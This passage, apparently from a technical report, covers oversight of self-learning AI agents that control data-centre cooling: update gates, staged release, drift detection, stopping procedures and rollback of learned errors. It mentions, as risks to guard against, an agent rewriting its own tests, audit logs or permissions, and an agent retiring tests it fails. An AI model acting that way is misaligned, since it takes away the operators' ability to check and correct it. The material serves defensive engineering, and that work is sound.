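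Drills in one hall at a time also don't show whether the shared chillers can support every hall in fallback. If a bad update makes all ten monitors switch their halls to fallback at once, all ten halls will need 22 °C water from the same chillers. The chillers may not be able to supply it, and the fallback will then take longer than engineers measured in a single hall. Engineers can calculate the combined demand, test it with two or three halls, and then either stagger the fallback setpoints or keep enough chiller capacity in reserve.

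The hardest failures to repair come from hazards that nobody wrote down. In the earlier pump example, half speed let the coolant leave the racks at 47 °C while the supply stayed at 27 °C. A monitor that checked only the supply temperature would have let this continue, however well its designers had verified it. Two independent monitors of the supply temperature would both have missed it, and so would a drill, unless somebody happened to check the chip temperature. A controller rewarded for saving energy makes such gaps more likely to matter, because it keeps trying whatever the limits allow. A second team that didn't write the limits can help by tracing what each control can affect. The permission list already needs limits on results, such as chip temperature, and these also help because they can catch problems whose causes neither team has thought of.

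## Testing what the agent has learned before it takes effect

A run-time check stops a plant controller from breaking a written limit, but a badly retrained controller can still waste energy, trigger the fallback every afternoon or reach an unsafe state that the limits don't cover. The operator would rather discover these faults before the new version takes control. The time available for testing depends on how the agent learns, which the operator can choose separately for each store of the agent's persistent state.

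### Frozen, scheduled or continuous

A frozen agent no longer learns, so its engineers' test results hold until the plant itself changes. Medical regulators have also had to choose between freezing software and letting it keep learning. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved machine-learning medical software only in "locked" form, with a separate review for each update. They point out that this approach gives up a key advantage of machine learning, the ability to improve from new data.

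Scheduled retraining keeps most of that advantage and still leaves time for tests. In 2019 the FDA proposed that a manufacturer state in advance which kinds of change it plans and how it will test them. The manufacturer could then release any change that passed those tests without asking the FDA again. An operator could agree the same terms with the supplier of a cooling controller.

Continuous updating adapts fastest, which is most useful after an unannounced change, such as a valve starting to stick. But a controller that updates continuously will change during a two-week test, so the results won't describe the version running at the end. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, distinguish between certifying one frozen version and certifying the training procedure that produces versions. Testing a procedure takes many separate training runs and supports a claim only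 about the average result, which may not describe the version now running.

Results can vary a lot from run to run. Lin and colleagues gave their simulated trading agents the same five learning episodes in three different orders. The SkillOpt method finished 5.6 points (in the benchmark's own units) above a non-learning agent with the original order, but 3.9 points below it with the order reversed.

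Most sites will want a mixture of modes. The example site might choose these:

- The limits, the tests and the settings that control learning stay frozen, and only people change them.
- Skills and workflow rules change only in scheduled releases, because they can trigger actions and seldom need to change the same day.
- The plant controllers' weights change once a month, and also after cleaning or recalibration.
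- The operations agent may write a memory entry at any time, but later tasks can't use the entry until it has passed a short test.
- A few small numerical corrections change continuously within fixed bounds.

Lin and colleagues suggest a similar division for future research, in which notes and skills are used for fast, reversible adaptation and weights are changed only after repeated evidence. The list above is stricter about skills because a script in a data centre can shut a valve.

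### Six steps for admitting an update

The same procedure can serve a retrained controller and a new script for the operations agent:

1. Record the update's origin, including the data or tickets behind it, the version it started from and every store it changes.
2. Test it on a fixed set of cases that includes rare conditions.
3. Compare its results with those of a fixed reference version and of the version now in control.
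4. Run it beside the live version without authority, so that it receives real readings but its outputs go only to a log.
5. Release it in stages, starting with one hall.
6. Give it an expiry date and an owner, who is responsible for it until then.

If the update fails any step, the live version stays in place.

The record has to list every store because one update can change several. An operations agent that learns to handle leak alarms faster might do so by adding a note, editing a script and dropping a confirmation step. Researchers call the prompts, tools, memory and code around a language model its harness. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that a safety analysis has to split a harness update into these separate changes. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a simpler method of changing one component at a time and running the old and new versions on the same tasks,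 so that any consistent difference comes from that component.

For a plant controller, the fixed test set might cover heatwaves, generator starts, chiller failures and faulty sensors, along with checks like BCOOLER's unit tests. Each rare condition needs its own pass mark, because failing one barely changes the average score.

A language-model agent also needs to be tested several times on each case. Lin and colleagues ran an agent with one learned skill document 50 times on a familiar episode, and it beat the agent without learning 43 times. On a less familiar episode, it did worse 48 times.

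Test cases lose their value if engineers keep using them to choose between candidate models. In a small image-recognition trial, Wu and colleagues picked a candidate that scored 0.43 percentage points higher than the current model on the data used for choosing. On fresh draws from a separate pool of images, it scored 0.02 points lower, and they rejected it. Engineers can guard against this by withholding some cases until the final test and adding new ones after incidents.

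Failed attempts also need to be counted. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an agent that submits 20 useless updates has a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). For the same reason, Wu and colleagues don't let a restart reset the count.

The agent must not be able to change the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of past attempts in a layer that candidates can't rewrite. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) requires different rules for edits to an agent's guidance and edits to the program that checks its answers. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) would also prevent the agent from changing audit logs and permission boundaries.

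In shadow running, the candidate receives live readings but controls nothing. This exposes it to odd readings that no test set contains. Engineers can count how often the run-time check would have blocked it and look at where it disagrees with the live controller, but they can't see what its choices would have led to. If the live controller sets 25 °C and the candidate would have set 26 °C, the log contains only the temperatures that followed 25 °C.

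A staged release provides that missing evidence while limiting any damage. The example site could run a new controller in one hall for two weeks, then in three more for two weeks, and then in all but one. The last hall would keep the reference version for comparison. Each stage should include some time at full load, because the half-speed pump setting in the earlier example looked harmless in a lightly loaded hall.

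A few trouble-free weeks in a few halls are still weak evidence about rare faults. After 14 trouble-free days in one hall, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/14, or 21% a day, by the rule of thumb used earlier. By the end of the second stage, the site has 70 trouble-free hall-days, and the upper limit falls to about 4%. A release during a mild month also doesn't test the agent in a heatwave, however many halls take part, so a staged release can't replace the rare cases in the test set.

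Software companies have long released programs in stages, but this practice is less established for agents that modify themselves. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) still lists staged release, rollback rules and test sets for catching lost abilities as future work. Some systems already do part of this. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests each edit on tasks the agent did not learn from, and accepts it only if performance improves without unacceptable losses elsewhere.

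The expiry date guards against changes that testers could not foresee. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends permissions with time limits, and warns that an agent shouldn't gain authority just by creating a new capability. It also identifies an open problem, which is how to withdraw permissions when something they depend on changes. A site can partly solve this by tying expiry to events as well as dates. For instance, the correction for hall 7's sensor would expire when a technician replaces or recalibrates the sensor, or after 90 days if nobody does.

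### Weights, notes, skills and workflow rules

The steps are the same for every store, but the content of the tests differs:

| Store | Main test | First stage of release | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Forecasts and chosen settings on the fixed cases | One hall | After major equipment work, or when a tested successor is ready |
| Memory entry | Whether it is true, and whether it changes answers to unrelated alarms | Only the hall it came from | When the condition it describes ends |
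| Skill | Runs on a test system, including cases where it should refuse to act | One hall, with approval for each use | When a tool or machine it uses changes |
| Workflow rule | Replay of past incidents through the whole workflow | One type of incident | At a quarterly review |

Notes are the easiest to read, but a person who checks only whether a note is true can miss its effect on other tasks. An accurate note about false low-flow alarms in hall 3 misled the agent in hall 5. The test therefore has to run the agent on alarms from other halls, with and without the note.

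Some methods wait for repeated evidence before they use a note. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, one memory method activated a rule after a single episode and another required two. The method that waited scored slightly better on new tasks, but only about as well as the agent that learned nothing. It still let the agent withdraw a rule at once, which is sensible for a data centre because removing a note usually does less harm than acting on a wrong one. Repeated success doesn't prove that a note is right, though, and the operations agent closed low-flow alarms successfully twice before it wrote the skill that later overheated hall 8.

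Engineers can also make candidates less likely to damage old abilities in the first place. Yu and colleagues, whose experiments measured forgetting, used a different protection for each store. For weights, they add a penalty to the training error:

½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is one weight, θᵢ,old is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly earlier tasks depend on it. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.005 if Fᵢ is 1, so training can change the less important weights more freely. A cooling engineer would have to calculate F from heatwaves and generator starts as well as ordinary days, or the penalty would protect only what the agent learned from ordinary days.

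Yu and colleagues gave the program that rewrites workflows a list of the original workflow's aims, output rules and ways of avoiding failure. When the skill library was full, they merged entries so that useful old procedures survived. They also discouraged the deletion of memory entries that had helped before. These protections improve the candidate updates, but the updates still need testing.

### Why the reference version has to stay fixed

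Suppose the site accepts any update that is at most 0.5% worse than the version it replaces, because smaller differences are hard to measure. If every update uses the full allowance, performance after 60 updates is

0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74

of the original, a loss of about 26%. With monthly updates this takes five years, and with daily updates two months. Every single comparison shows a negligible difference. A comparison with the original version would reveal the decline within the first few updates.

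Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Each new drug is slightly worse than the last, so the standard slowly falls. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software that sorts patients into two groups, measuring the share of sick patients it caught and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving them, and both measures ended up significantly worse.

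Comparing new versions only with a fixed reference can miss a decline in performance. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then went through declines and recoveries. Comparing them only with the original version worked about as badly as approving everything, because even the declining versions beat the original. If a data centre's original controller saves 10% of cooling energy and the best later version saves 15%, a new version that saves 10% passes the comparison but loses a third of the savings.

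Feng and colleagues' remedy is to require that each update be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. A site with monthly updates can do this with little extra work by rerunning the old versions on stored cases.

The reference version stays fixed, but engineers have to run it again and update its score when the plant changes. After contractors replace a chiller, for example, last year's energy figures no longer provide a fair comparison. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that earlier methods for controlling bad approvals work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

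### A trial of update safeguards

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues also used their trading benchmark to test acceptance rules. Each agent kept what it learned in a text document of skills and proposed new versions at each of five points. An open rule applied no safeguards, while a safeguarded rule required improvement on validation episodes and limited losses on earlier ones. The researchers then tested all the proposed versions, and the current one, on episodes not used in the selection.

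| Measure | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of the possible gain that the rule captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Accepted updates that improved results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates that the rule selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful commits (accepted updates that made results worse) | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements (better candidates not selected) | 0.0% | 16.5% |

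The safeguards halved the rate of harmful commits, mainly by accepting fewer updates, since decisions to accept or reject an update still matched the results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. That would be little better than chance if every candidate were either better or worse, but the definition of agreement doesn't explain how ties count.

The definitions also don't state what the harmful and missed percentages are shares of, which affects how reassuring they are. A separate comparison in the paper shows that the share of occasions on which the agent saved an update fell by 61 percentage points with safeguards. If the open rule saved one every time, the safeguarded rule did so about 39% of the time. Should the 6.2% refer to all occasions, then

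6.2 / 39 ≈ 16%

of the accepted updates were harmful, a higher share than the open rule's 12.4%. If 6.2% is already a share of accepted updates, the gate really did make each one safer. The same comparison gives a fall in harmful commits of only 3.3 points, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same decisions.

The open rule's 0% for missed improvements probably means that the rule, which has no gates, never kept the old document when a better one was available. It doesn't mean that the rule found every beneficial candidate, since it selected only about half of them.

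Despite these uncertainties, the safeguards seem to have been worth having. They raised scores by 0.37 points on familiar tasks and 1.42 points on less familiar ones, and reduced the average loss of earlier abilities. Letting the agent propose four candidates instead of one produced better candidates, but the score on less familiar tasks fell by 1.46 points. An operator with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on better test cases before more candidates.

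A gate can reject an update that the agent needs. For example, the SkillBoost method had to choose between several new documents after the market's behaviour changed. One document gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost 2.9 points on average on tasks from before the change, and SkillBoost rejected it because results had got worse on too many validation cases. The same could happen at the example site after contractors replace the chiller controls, when some old test cases reward behaviour that is now wrong. An engineer then has to decide which cases no longer apply, because an agent with that power could retire any test it fails.

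### Thirty updates at 6.2%

A 6.2% risk may sound acceptable for one update, but a learning agent makes many. If each of 30 updates independently had a 6.2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful update would be

1 − (1 − 0.062)³⁰ ≈ 85%

Ten halls with monthly updates go through 30 updates in three months. At the open rule's risk of 12.4% per update, the chance of at least one failure over those 30 updates would be 98%. To keep that chance below 5%, each update would need a risk of no more than about 0.17%.

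This is an illustration and can't reliably predict failures in a cooling plant. In the benchmark, a commit was harmful if it reduced trading performance on unseen episodes by any amount, and a similarly small loss in a data hall might only waste a little electricity. The rate also depends on how many bad candidates the agent proposes, and we can learn almost nothing about a neural network retraining on a month of temperatures from a language model rewriting trading advice. Real updates also aren't independent, because a faulty sensor that spoils one month's data can spoil the next month's update as well, or those of several halls at once.

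A site has to measure how often its own tests accept harmful updates and reject useful ones. It can test deliberately damaged updates, such as a controller trained on readings that are one degree too low, and count how many pass. It can also retest a sample of rejected updates on later data to see how many would have helped.

### Updates that come with a guarantee

Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace such measured rates with mathematical guarantees. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use two gates. An update has to help enough on tasks that the agent was failing, and change little on tasks that already worked. The overall gain is then at least

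L − (1 − Z)δ

Z is the share of tasks the agent fails, and L is the improvement on those tasks, measured as a change in the overall average. δ is the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on tasks the agent succeeds at.

Suppose the operations agent mishandles 10% of faults, and an update to its scripts adds 3 points to its overall score by fixing some of them. If scores on the other 90% change by at most 2 points on average, the overall gain is at least 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 points. If those scores could change by up to 4 points on average, the guaranteed gain is 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6 points, so the gate rejects the update, even though it might be an improvement. The full rule also subtracts an allowance for measurement error.

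This caution limits how good an agent can become under the rule. If δ is 2 points and measurement error takes another point, the ceiling is about 97%. An agent that already handles 98% of cases is above that ceiling, so no further update can pass. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses lets the agent improve further, but the testing needed grows as the gains get smaller.

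Wu and colleagues limit the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the agent. They set a total error budget, such as 5%, and give each test a smaller share than the one before, so that the shares never add up to more than the budget, however many tests are run. Under one schedule, the k-th test gets 5% / [k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.

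They tried this in 2,000 simulated runs in which a program adjusted its own numerical settings. When updates only had to pass a quick screening test, the program accepted at least one that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. With the budget, it accepted no such updates, but the tests needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each update also let none through and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budget did.

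A shrinking error allowance also makes real improvements harder to recognise. In one calculation, the chance of recognising a modest improvement was 29% with a 5% error allowance, but under 5% with the smaller allowance for the tenth test.

For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired comparisons that is enough for a simple test:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α the allowed chance of a false acceptance and β the chance of missing the improvement. With α = 5% and β = 20%, detecting an improvement of 0.05 takes about 7,200 comparisons, which is 25 days of five-minute records from one hall. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about 180,000, or 625 days. Consecutive records are very similar, so the real times would be longer. More efficient tests exist, but a site that retrains every day can't expect to prove that each day's small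 change is an improvement.

Such a certificate covers the average score but, as Wu and colleagues note, doesn't limit catastrophic losses, so the heatwave and generator cases still need their own pass marks. Sengupta builds on their method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), but says his combined system has no proof of safety when the agent proposes its own edits.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general case, no program that always reaches a decision can be a perfect gate, accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change. With a limited test and a finite list of candidates, a gate can do both as measured by the test score, but true performance may fall while that score rises. Some trade-off between accepting harmful updates and rejecting useful ones therefore seems unavoidable, and the operators of a data hall with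 a hard temperature limit have good reason to reject more useful updates if that lets fewer harmful ones through.

### What can still adapt within minutes

Operators may object that all this testing removes the benefit of learning. A controller that waits six weeks for each release runs on old information for most of that time. The delay can be dangerous, as when a heat exchanger fouls and the supply temperature reaches 27.1 °C while the January forecast is still 26.4 °C.

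In that case, the controller can adapt quickly without retraining its network. Engineers can freeze the network and add one adjustable number, b, to its temperature forecast. The controller sets b to its average forecasting error over the past day, within bounds of 0 and 0.5 °C. As the exchanger fouls, b rises to 0.5, and the corrected forecast becomes 26.9 ± 0.2 °C. With α = 1 in the earlier filter, this gives 27.1 °C, so the controller rejects the setting. (The numbers are illustrative.)

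Engineers can test this arrangement in advance with b at 0 and at 0.5 °C. These tests cover the safety of every value in between, because a larger b only makes the filter stricter. The lower bound is 0 because a negative correction would let the hall run warmer, possibly in response to a sensor that reads too low. When b stays at its upper bound for a day, the controller alerts an engineer, who looks for the cause and can start retraining early.

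*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives theoretical support for such bounds. It proves that the usual guarantees about learning from data survive self-modification only if the models the agent can turn itself into have a fixed limit on their capacity. Capacity is roughly how complicated a pattern a model can fit. Letting the agent adjust one bounded number adds very little capacity, but an agent that may rewrite its own structure has no such limit unless somebody imposes one. Many small corrections can still combine badly, so a site should allow only a few and test them together at their extreme values.

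The operations agent can also use some new information at once. For example, it can use a note that a server is out for repair until Friday, provided the note expires on Friday and can't be used to authorise any action. A new rule about which alarms to close has to go through the full procedure first.

This doesn't help with every sudden change. If a valve sticks and the hall starts to respond differently to every setting, no single correction will fix the forecast. A controller that retrained within the hour might well find a good new policy, but the site can instead hand the hall to the fallback controller until engineers have repaired the valve or tested a new version. The hall uses more energy in the meantime, perhaps for several days. This may be too cautious for a shopping centre, but in a hall full of expensive servers a few days of extra cooling will usually cost less than a bad update.

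## Detecting drift, stopping the agent and undoing what it learned

An update can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Operators therefore have to monitor agents while they run, and be able to stop them and remove what they have learned.

Suppose the example site is in its first weeks and retrains its controllers every night, with no test before a new version takes control. On 1 June, a technician puts one of hall 4's supply sensors in a cold reference bath for an afternoon, and the log records the cold readings as if they came from the coolant. That night, the controller learns that warm settings produce a cool supply. From 2 June its forecasts are about 0.2 °C too low, and it runs the hall slightly warmer than it should. (Everything in this example is illustrative.)

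### What to watch instead of the energy bill

Hall 4's energy bill falls, because a warmer supply means less work for the chillers. Anyone watching the bill would think the controller had improved. The bill is a poor alarm even for faults that waste energy, since weather and computing load usually move it much more than a small fault does. Six other signals are more useful:

| Signal | What a change may mean | What can mislead |
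|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | The plant has changed, or the controller has learned something wrong | Retraining on a faulty sensor makes the error shrink |
| Interventions by the run-time check | The controller is pushing against its limits | Hot weather raises the count, and a broken check lowers it to zero |
| Distance from the reference version | Learning has changed the agent's behaviour | The change may be an improvement |
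| Use of the action budget | The controller keeps moving in one direction | A new season can have the same effect |
| Changes in memory and permissions | The agent has new rules or wider access | A harmful entry can look harmless |
| Results on periodic test scenarios | The agent has lost an ability it rarely uses | The agent may have learned the scenarios |

Engineers should compare the controller's forecasts with readings from a sensor it doesn't learn from, and run the frozen reference version on the same inputs. If both versions forecast worse than before, the plant or an input sensor has probably changed. If only the live version forecasts worse, as in hall 4, it has probably learned something wrong.

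For agents built on language models, Chen and colleagues propose a distance measure called boundary drift. Engineers choose a fixed set of safety tests, record the original agent's decisions, and repeat the tests as the agent learns. If the operations agent changes its decision on 3 of 40 test requests, a simple count gives a drift of 7.5%. The measure treats added caution and lost caution alike, so somebody has to read the three cases to see which occurred.

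Chen and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of failures, correct refusals and near misses that an agent keeps or consults when it selects updates. An operations agent that kept two of 20 such experiences would score 10%, and its notes would probably make its procedures look safer than they are. Neither measure is established yet.

### A test for slow drift

Hall 4's forecast error never looks alarming on any one day. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test can still catch it by adding up small errors in the same direction. For each day t it calculates

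Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the day's average error (measured temperature minus forecast) divided by its normal standard deviation. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a plain running sum stays near zero for seven groups of measurements and begins to climb at the eighth, when the true average rises.

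For hall 4, let the standard deviation be 0.2 °C, k = 0.5 and h = 4. S starts at zero on 2 June:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (°C) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| z | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| S | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The alarm comes after the ninth day. The largest error, 0.28 °C, is 1.4 standard deviations, and a healthy controller would have an error at least that large about one day in 12.

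With h = 5, the alarm would not have sounded yet. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a software guide, explains that h = 4 detects a small shift sooner than h = 5 but gives more false alarms. One way to choose, according to the statistics-software company SAS, is by average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for independent, normally distributed errors, gives these averages for k = 0.5:

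| Threshold | False alarm in one hall | False alarm somewhere in ten halls | Delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Delay after a shift of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4 | Every 340 days | Every 34 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| h = 5 | Every 940 days | Every 94 days | 10 days | 4 days |

Real errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, which makes false alarms more frequent. Engineers should therefore also test the threshold on past data.

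The site can stop the agent's learning at every alarm, because a day or two without retraining does almost no harm. False alarms come every month or so, which is too often to hand a hall to the fallback controller each time, so the site can wait to do that until a comparison with the reference version confirms the fault.

The delay also determines how long a site has to keep old versions. If the example site kept them for only a week, it would have no clean version left when the alarm went off.

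### Stopping in the right order

After a confirmed drift alarm, staff can stop the agent in four steps:

1. Freeze learning. They stop the retraining and block all writes to memory, skills and workflow rules, so that the agent can't learn from the incident or overwrite evidence.
2. Withdraw authority. They revoke the agent's credentials and make the building management system reject its setpoints. They also cancel queued actions and scheduled scripts, which could otherwise run without the agent.
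3. Hand over to the fallback controller. One switch should perform this step and the withdrawal of the plant controller's authority, so that the hall always has a controller.
4. Preserve records. They copy the agent's four stores, the old versions, the logs and the sensor readings before anyone repairs anything. Chen and colleagues advise people to quarantine suspect items and record their origins before deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident.

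This order suits slow drift, when there are hours to respond. If the hall's temperature is already near its limit, the run-time check hands over control first and the other steps follow.

An action may still be in progress when staff withdraw the agent's authority. If the agent sent a valve a command to close and lost its connection before the reply, nobody knows whether the valve moved. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, a system that handles this problem for online services such as payments. It keeps an action reserved while the outcome is unknown, and allows one replacement only after establishing that the original had no effect and can't arrive late. In 80 tests of retries, collisions and crashes, no action took effect twice. With the strictest setting, though, success on harmless tasks in a separate benchmark fell by 35 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. In a plant,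 staff can often avoid that loss by checking the valve's position.

### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Suppose hall 4 is at 26.5 °C and the fallback controller's setpoint is 22 °C. If the fallback applied that setpoint at once, the chillers would jump to high power and the valves would open suddenly. The safety mechanisms DeepMind (2018) lists for Google's cooling system include smooth transfer during failovers to prevent sudden changes. At the example site, the fallback could lower the setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes and reach 22 °C in 45 minutes. It should move faster if the hall is close to its limit.

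Stopping an operations agent can also interrupt a job halfway through. If the agent has closed a rack's coolant valve but not yet shut down the servers, stopping it leaves the servers running without cooling. Every procedure the agent may run therefore needs marked points where it can safely stop. If the agent stops between two of these points, a simple, separate program has to finish the step or reverse it.

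Two power failures at AWS show that testing whether a backup starts isn't enough. In Virginia, a voltage spike made two data centres switch to their generators. AWS reports that one switched normally, but at the other the generators started and then failed to supply a stable voltage as they came into service. The servers ran on the uninterruptible power supply until utility power returned. In another outage, the utility's voltage sagged for an unusually long time instead of failing completely. According to AWS, the breakers that should have isolated the site's flywheel reserve opened too slowly, and the stored energy drained into the grid.

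Fallback drills should also cover partial failures, which can be harder to handle than a clean disconnection. Staff can make the agent reply late, repeat an old setpoint or lose half its sensors, then check whether any of its commands still reach the equipment after the handover.

A control-system failure can also disable the backup cooling. In Tokyo in August 2019, one such failure stopped several redundant cooling systems, and a small percentage of servers overheated and shut down. According to AWS's notice, reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, the chillers were restored 2 hours 45 minutes after the first shutdowns. Petri quotes Amazon as saying that a control-system failure in Frankfurt disabled multiple air handlers. Data Center Dynamics reports that a fire-suppression system then removed oxygen from the air, so staff couldn't enter the hall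 for about an hour. A manual override located only inside the hall would have been useless during that time. The accounts of these outages mention no learning agent, but a site that installs one will depend on the same kinds of handover.

### Why yesterday's version has the same fault

Hall 4's alarm sounds on the morning of 11 June. The site has retrained the controller every night on the whole log, including the cold readings from 1 June, so the first faulty version has been followed by nine more trained on the same bad data. Restoring the previous day's version would bring back one of those nine. The version from 31 May is clean, but if the site restores it and retrains it that night on the same log, the controller will be faulty again the next day.

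The error has also spread beyond the controller. On 6 June the operations agent read hall 4's low forecasts, concluded that the hall had spare cooling capacity, and wrote a rule that runs the facility pumps at 80% speed. An engineer saw the same forecasts and approved the rule for halls 4, 5 and 6. The controllers in halls 5 and 6 have each retrained five times since then, with the pumps running slower. Restoring an old controller won't remove the pump rule.

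The team first traces everything that came from the cold readings and decides what to do with each item:

| What the error reached | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings from the afternoon of 1 June | Marks them invalid and keeps a copy as evidence |
| Ten versions of hall 4's controller | Quarantines them all |
| Hall 4's readings from 2 to 10 June | Keeps them, because they are accurate |
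| The pump rule and its copies | Withdraws them from all three halls at once |
| Ten versions of the controllers in halls 5 and 6 | Quarantines them until they pass tests at full pump speed |
| Pump speeds in three halls | Restores them one hall at a time |
| Tickets and manuals that mention the rule | Corrects them and links them to the incident |

Throwing away all the data from those nine days would be a mistake. A faulty controller chose the settings, but the sensors recorded what happened, and their measurements contradict the cold readings.

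### Tracing and withdrawing what came from the error

The team can withdraw only what it finds, and even a nearly complete record can leave out a lot, because a single missing link between items can hide everything further down the chain. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents whose summaries, saved results and skills came from earlier information. The researchers deleted or corrected that information, or changed a tool it described. With 1% of the links missing from the record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair. With 5% missing, 61.8% did.

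Six existing memory systems that don't trace such chains left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items in use. At least 92.4% of the agents' later actions still relied on invalid information.

Zhao and colleagues withdraw every affected item first and rebuild afterwards. An item returns to use only after it passes a set of checks and everything it depends on has been repaired. If the record is complete, no invalid item stays in use, but this follows from the design and not from an experiment. Depending on the benchmark and the type of change, the method restored only 5 to 45% of the items it could try to repair. Trying to repair all of them raised this only to between 6 and 49%, so an operator should expect to lose much of what the agent derived from a bad source.

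The checks also have to cover more than format. Checking format alone gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, compared with 29.8% for testing the task alone.

### Rebuilding from a clean point

Hall 4's neural networks are small, and the site already retrains them every night. The simplest repair is to train new ones from random weights on the corrected log. If training instead continues from the current weights, the cold readings may still have some influence on the networks.

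Fully retraining a large language model may take too much computing. Zhao and colleagues compared it with methods that try to remove particular content from a model's existing weights. Full retraining scored 91.8% for suppressing the unwanted content, and their preferred method scored 86.4% with less than an eighth of the computing. When they repaired only the weights, 83.4% of later actions still used invalid information, because the agent's old notes and procedures remained. When they repaired only the notes and procedures, suppression in the weights stayed at 12.5%. An agent that has stored an error in both its weights and its notes or procedures therefore needs both repairs.

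*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied memory repair in 150 simulated tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Each agent had already given a wrong answer because of a faulty memory, and the researchers identified that memory for the repair method. The method follows recorded dependencies from the faulty memory, keeps conclusions that have other support, and reruns only the steps that matter for the answer. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. The final column gives the share of all tasks that recovered and also passed this repeat.

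| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failed again when repeated | Model calls per task | Lasting repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Trace dependencies, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
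| Trace dependencies, rerun most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

Selective repair produced the most correct answers immediately, but rerunning most of the steps produced more lasting repairs. Rerunning needed about four times as many model calls, which is a small burden compared with a second failure in a data hall. Out-of-date memories were the hardest to repair selectively, and 78.1% of the failures they caused returned. This is worrying for data centres, where maintenance constantly makes memories out of date.

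These results provide less evidence about removing memories derived from a faulty one than the study's design suggests. Of 143 such memories that might have needed removal, 141 had other support, and the method quarantined none. Wang and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

### Restoring the plant and letting the agent learn again

Engineers have to compare the current plant settings with those from 31 May one by one and reverse only the changes that came from the error. Reloading all the old settings would also undo valid changes, such as a valve setting that a technician may have changed for a good reason on 8 June. The engineers return the pumps to full speed before the rebuilt controller takes over, and confirm the change with flow meters.

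The repair is finished only if the hall still runs normally after learning is switched back on. Chen and colleagues recommend letting the agent learn for a fixed number of updates and then repeating the safety tests, because a copy that nobody found may bring the error back. The example site might allow nine nightly retrainings, in hall 4 only, since the original error took that long to trigger the alarm.

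The drift test can be made faster during this period by starting S above zero, which JMP calls a "head start". If S started at 2 and the same errors returned, its values would be 2.1, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.2, so the alarm would sound on day four instead of day nine. JMP cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier showing that the head start has little effect when nothing is wrong.

If the error returns, the team needs to check first whether somebody has put a sensor in a cold bath again, and only then look for a missed copy.

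### How much evidence there is for recovery

Chen and colleagues find that most published work deals with what an agent stores, retrieves and does, and with local containment. They call the evidence on repairing descendants and on testing after learning resumes "sparse". Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and evaluated methods they compare, none directly tests rollback or verified deletion, though two partly test rollback and two partly test deletion.

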